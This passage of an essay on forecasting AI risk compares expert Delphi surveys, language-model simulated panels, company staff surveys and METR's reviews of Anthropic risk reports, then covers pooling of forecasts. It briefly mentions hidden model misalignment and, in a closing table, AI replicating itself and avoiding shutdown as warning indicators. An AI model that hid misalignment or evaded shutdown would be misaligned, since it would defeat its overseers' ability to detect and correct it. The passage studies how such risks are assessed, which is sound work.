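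They acknowledge that their method probably understates the total when a few enormous losses dominate, because experts estimate averages and not the full range of outcomes. They also note that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They hope to get some outside feedback by registering predictions for experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers.

### Why 272 experts gave higher figures than LEAP

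*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. They rated 24 types of AI risk. Each person rated only the types they knew about, so the number of raters per type ranged from 34 to 163. For each type, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

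Assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, participants gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophic harm of at least 10%. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. The definition of "pragmatic" was deliberately vague, so participants may have had quite different policies in mind.

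In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. In LEAP, a catastrophe has to kill more than a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study but not in LEAP.

LEAP's question about smaller events is a closer match. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, which is in the same range as the Delphi figures. The threshold therefore seems to explain most of the gap.

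That probably doesn't explain the whole difference. LEAP's smaller event requires only 50 deaths and can have any AI-related cause, so it should be more likely than a catastrophe from a single type of risk. Yet the Delphi study's highest figures are above 16%. Harms to democracy or privacy, which LEAP's question leaves out, may account for some of the difference. The answer form may account for more, since a participant with no real opinion who spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%.

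The Delphi figures are also means, while LEAP reports medians. If nine raters in ten say 2% and the tenth says 90%, the mean is 10.8% and the median is 2%. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians. Some participants nominated themselves, and all rated the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues accept that this may have raised the estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, lists framing, selection and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys generally.

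Combining the 18 figures into a single risk of catastrophe would be a mistake, because the study didn't ask how the risks overlap. With each figure at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the catastrophes were independent and 10% if a single cause produced all of them together. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results as a high chance that something on the list will happen.

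### Language models as the panel

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three or four months, which is a long time in AI. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with language models. One model plays five specialists with different backgrounds, each of whom gives an estimate and reasons. A model also acts as the mediator and summarises the answers before the next round.

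Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel's accuracy by asking it to predict an AI agent's success rate on three cybersecurity benchmarks from other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the specialists, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the other agents' average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks, so most of the accuracy came from what the models knew about particular agents. The specialists' plausible ranges were too narrow, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

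Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts, two on cyberattacks and one on how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Their simulated panels agreed with the humans on most quantities. They differed most on distant dates and open-ended counts, where the humans were also least certain. Murray and colleagues found that their own simulated panels closely matched one of two human groups. Compared with human experts, their models gave lower estimates of how much help attackers would get from an AI system that had mastered a benchmark of hacking competitions.

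An average error of five percentage points is tolerable for a probability near 50%, but too large for judging whether a risk is 0.3% or 3%. Five specialists played by one model also provide much less information than five independent opinions. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.8, averaging the five answers gives an error variance only 16% lower than using one. For AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute keeps one model from each family, which should help, though two of the four models at launch came from OpenAI and the other two from Anthropic.

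Simulated panels may be more useful for testing the questions. In one of the cyberattack studies, Lorenz and Fritz traced a consistent gap between the models' estimates and the human experts' to an ambiguous instruction. When they clarified it and ran the simulated panel again, the estimates agreed. An organiser could check for such problems in an afternoon, before asking experts for a month of their time.

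### Asking a company's own staff

Employees often see a new AI system months before outsiders do, but they may have the side interests described earlier. Anthropic has surveyed its staff about its models since at least May 2025, when it published the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 4, which included a section on an "internal model use survey". Anthropic also surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, recruited through internal channels and direct outreach, but that survey was about how they used Claude in their work.

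A survey of 16 employees played a much larger part in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. The company wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so those tests could no longer rule out that ability, and Anthropic relied mainly on the survey instead. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* made the details public.

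The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR objected that someone who chose it might believe anything from 0% to 50%. In the terms used earlier, the question is a single bet priced at 50%. The company needed a much lower threshold to support a claim that the risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

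Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest answer. Anthropic then sent direct messages to the other five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to think the company had put strong pressure on anyone.

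Checking only the alarming answers biases the result even if everyone is polite and sincere. Suppose eight of the 16 believe that the model meets the threshold, eight believe that it doesn't, and a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Eight people then say "yes", two of them by mistake. If the company checks only those eight, it corrects the two mistakes and counts six "yes" answers instead of eight, because it never checks the two people who meant "yes" but said "no". Checking everyone, or a random sample, avoids this bias.

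METR thought two parts of the survey's wording could also make people understate what the model could do. Staff read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether stricter safeguards were needed, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the survey and the rest of Anthropic's published case.

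### METR's review of the August report

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a company was right to call a risk low, so outcomes are unlikely to settle the question. An outside reviewer can at least check whether the evidence supports the company's judgement.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

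That last doubt is the most serious. Suppose the methods give a verdict of "low" 99% of the time when the risk is low and 90% of the time when it isn't. The verdict then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 1.1, however carefully the company did the work.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning better than its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither, and METR's conclusions didn't change.

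In November, METR published two further documents based on much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

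The reviewers and the company also expressed their main conclusions in words. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the claim that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", above four supporting claims that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of moderately reassuring evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent, but without numbers a reader can't tell how independent they must be. It would help if the company and the reviewer each wrote down a probability for the same event before comparing answers.

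### Protecting staff who give an unwelcome answer

Most of the weaknesses in the 16-person survey would be easy to fix. An outside collector, such as a university or an evaluation organisation, could send out the questions and keep the names. Each employee would have a code, so the collector could link answers over time, ask follow-up questions and make any payments. The company should receive only the answers, without a breakdown by team, because even that could identify someone in such a small group.

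The company should then publish every answer. Sixteen percentages fit on one line, and a reader who sees only a median of 1% can't tell that three people said 30%. An employee who is alone in giving a high number also has more reason to give it if the company will publish it than if it will only be averaged with the others.

To check whether the remaining pressure matters, the collector can put the same questions to a parallel panel of people with no stake in the company. The panel would need the same briefing as the staff, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If staff say 1% and outsiders say 5%, the staff may be under pressure or may know something reassuring. The collector can then give each group the other's written reasons, without names, and ask both again. If the staff know something reassuring, they can usually write it down, and the outsiders' estimates should fall after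 reading it, whereas staff who say 1% because of pressure have no argument from it that would persuade the outsiders.

### Averaging the stakes

The generator of a scoring rule also provides a way to combine forecasts. The organiser converts each probability p into its stake G'(p), averages the stakes, and finds the probability q that has this average as its stake:

G'(q) = the average of G'(pᵢ) over all forecasters i

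*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* calls this quasi-arithmetic pooling. If some forecasters deserve more weight, the organiser can use a weighted average.

Under the Brier rule, the stake is 2p − 1, so the method gives the ordinary average of the probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, the stake is the logarithm of the odds, so the method averages those logarithms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a 2023 collaboration in which the median probabilities were 20% among concerned experts and 0.12% among sceptics. The Brier rule combines these into 10.1%. Under the logarithmic rule, the stakes are −1.39 and −6.72, and their average of −4.06 corresponds to 1.7%.

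The conjugate form of the scoring rule shows what this achieves. A forecaster with stake xᵢ scores xᵢ·y − G*(xᵢ). If x̄ is the average stake, the forecasters' average score is x̄·y minus the average of G*(xᵢ), and the combined forecast scores x̄·y − G*(x̄). The combined forecast therefore beats the average forecaster by

the average of G*(xᵢ) − G*(x̄)

The gain is never negative, because G* is convex, and it doesn't depend on y, so it is the same whether or not the event happens. In the example, it is 0.095 under the logarithmic rule. No other forecast can guarantee as much. Under a strictly proper rule, someone who believed q would expect q to score best, so any other forecast must score worse than q in at least one outcome. If the organiser reported 10.1% under the logarithmic rule, she would beat the average forecaster by 1.87 if the catastrophe happened but by only 0.006 if it didn't.

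The guarantee covers only how the combined forecast scores relative to the forecasters' own forecasts, so it doesn't show that 1.7% is closer to the truth than 10.1%. Both methods also ignore the possibility that forecasters have separate evidence. If both engineers in the earlier example get an alarm and report 47%, either method gives a combined forecast of 47%, although the two alarms together justify 88%.

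The choice between them depends partly on which errors the organiser fears. Suppose 15 employees honestly say 1% and one says 50% to attract attention. The ordinary average rises to 4.1%, and the logarithmic one to only 1.3%. If the sixteenth employee instead says 0.001% to please the management, the ordinary average falls only to 0.94%, but the logarithmic one falls to 0.65%. A single report of zero would make the logarithmic average zero, so the organiser has to set a minimum permitted report, as with the scoring rule.

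The median stays at 1% in all these cases, which is a good reason to use it for a staff survey. It works badly for a panel split into two camps. The table shows panels of 22 people in which every sceptic says 0.12% and every concerned expert says 20%.

| Panel | Median | Average probability (Brier) | Average log odds (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sceptics, 10 concerned | 0.12% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
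| 11 of each | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 10 sceptics, 12 concerned | 20% | 11.0% | 2.2% |

Replacing two sceptics with two concerned experts multiplies the median by more than 160. The averages change less, but they also depend on whom the organiser invited, and none of them matches what any panellist believes.

### Reporting the disagreement

Suppose a government would require a licence for any technology with more than a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. An average probability of 10.1% would trigger the rule and a logarithmic average of 1.7% would not, although both come from the same two answers. An official who sees only one of these figures has no way of knowing that the method of averaging made the decision. The results of the 2023 collaboration could instead appear like this:

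| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Question | Will AI cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100? |
| Panel | 11 AI experts chosen because they were concerned, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters; April and May 2023 |
| Median before discussion | Concerned 25%, sceptics 0.10% |
| Median after eight weeks | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| Two group medians combined | 10.1% by averaging probabilities, 1.7% by averaging log odds |
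| Main disagreement | How dangerous AI would be after certain events, more than whether those events will happen by 2030 |
| Among the strongest indicators for both groups | Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown |

The second row matters as much as the numbers. The organisers picked people from opposite sides, so the results show how far apart the sides are but not how many experts belong to each. For a staff survey, the same row would show how many people were invited, how many answered and how many skipped the key question.

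The question should appear exactly as the panel saw it, which would have prevented the error that the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct in its first LEAP results. A group of 22 is also small enough to print every answer beneath the table, so that readers can combine the answers another way if they prefer.
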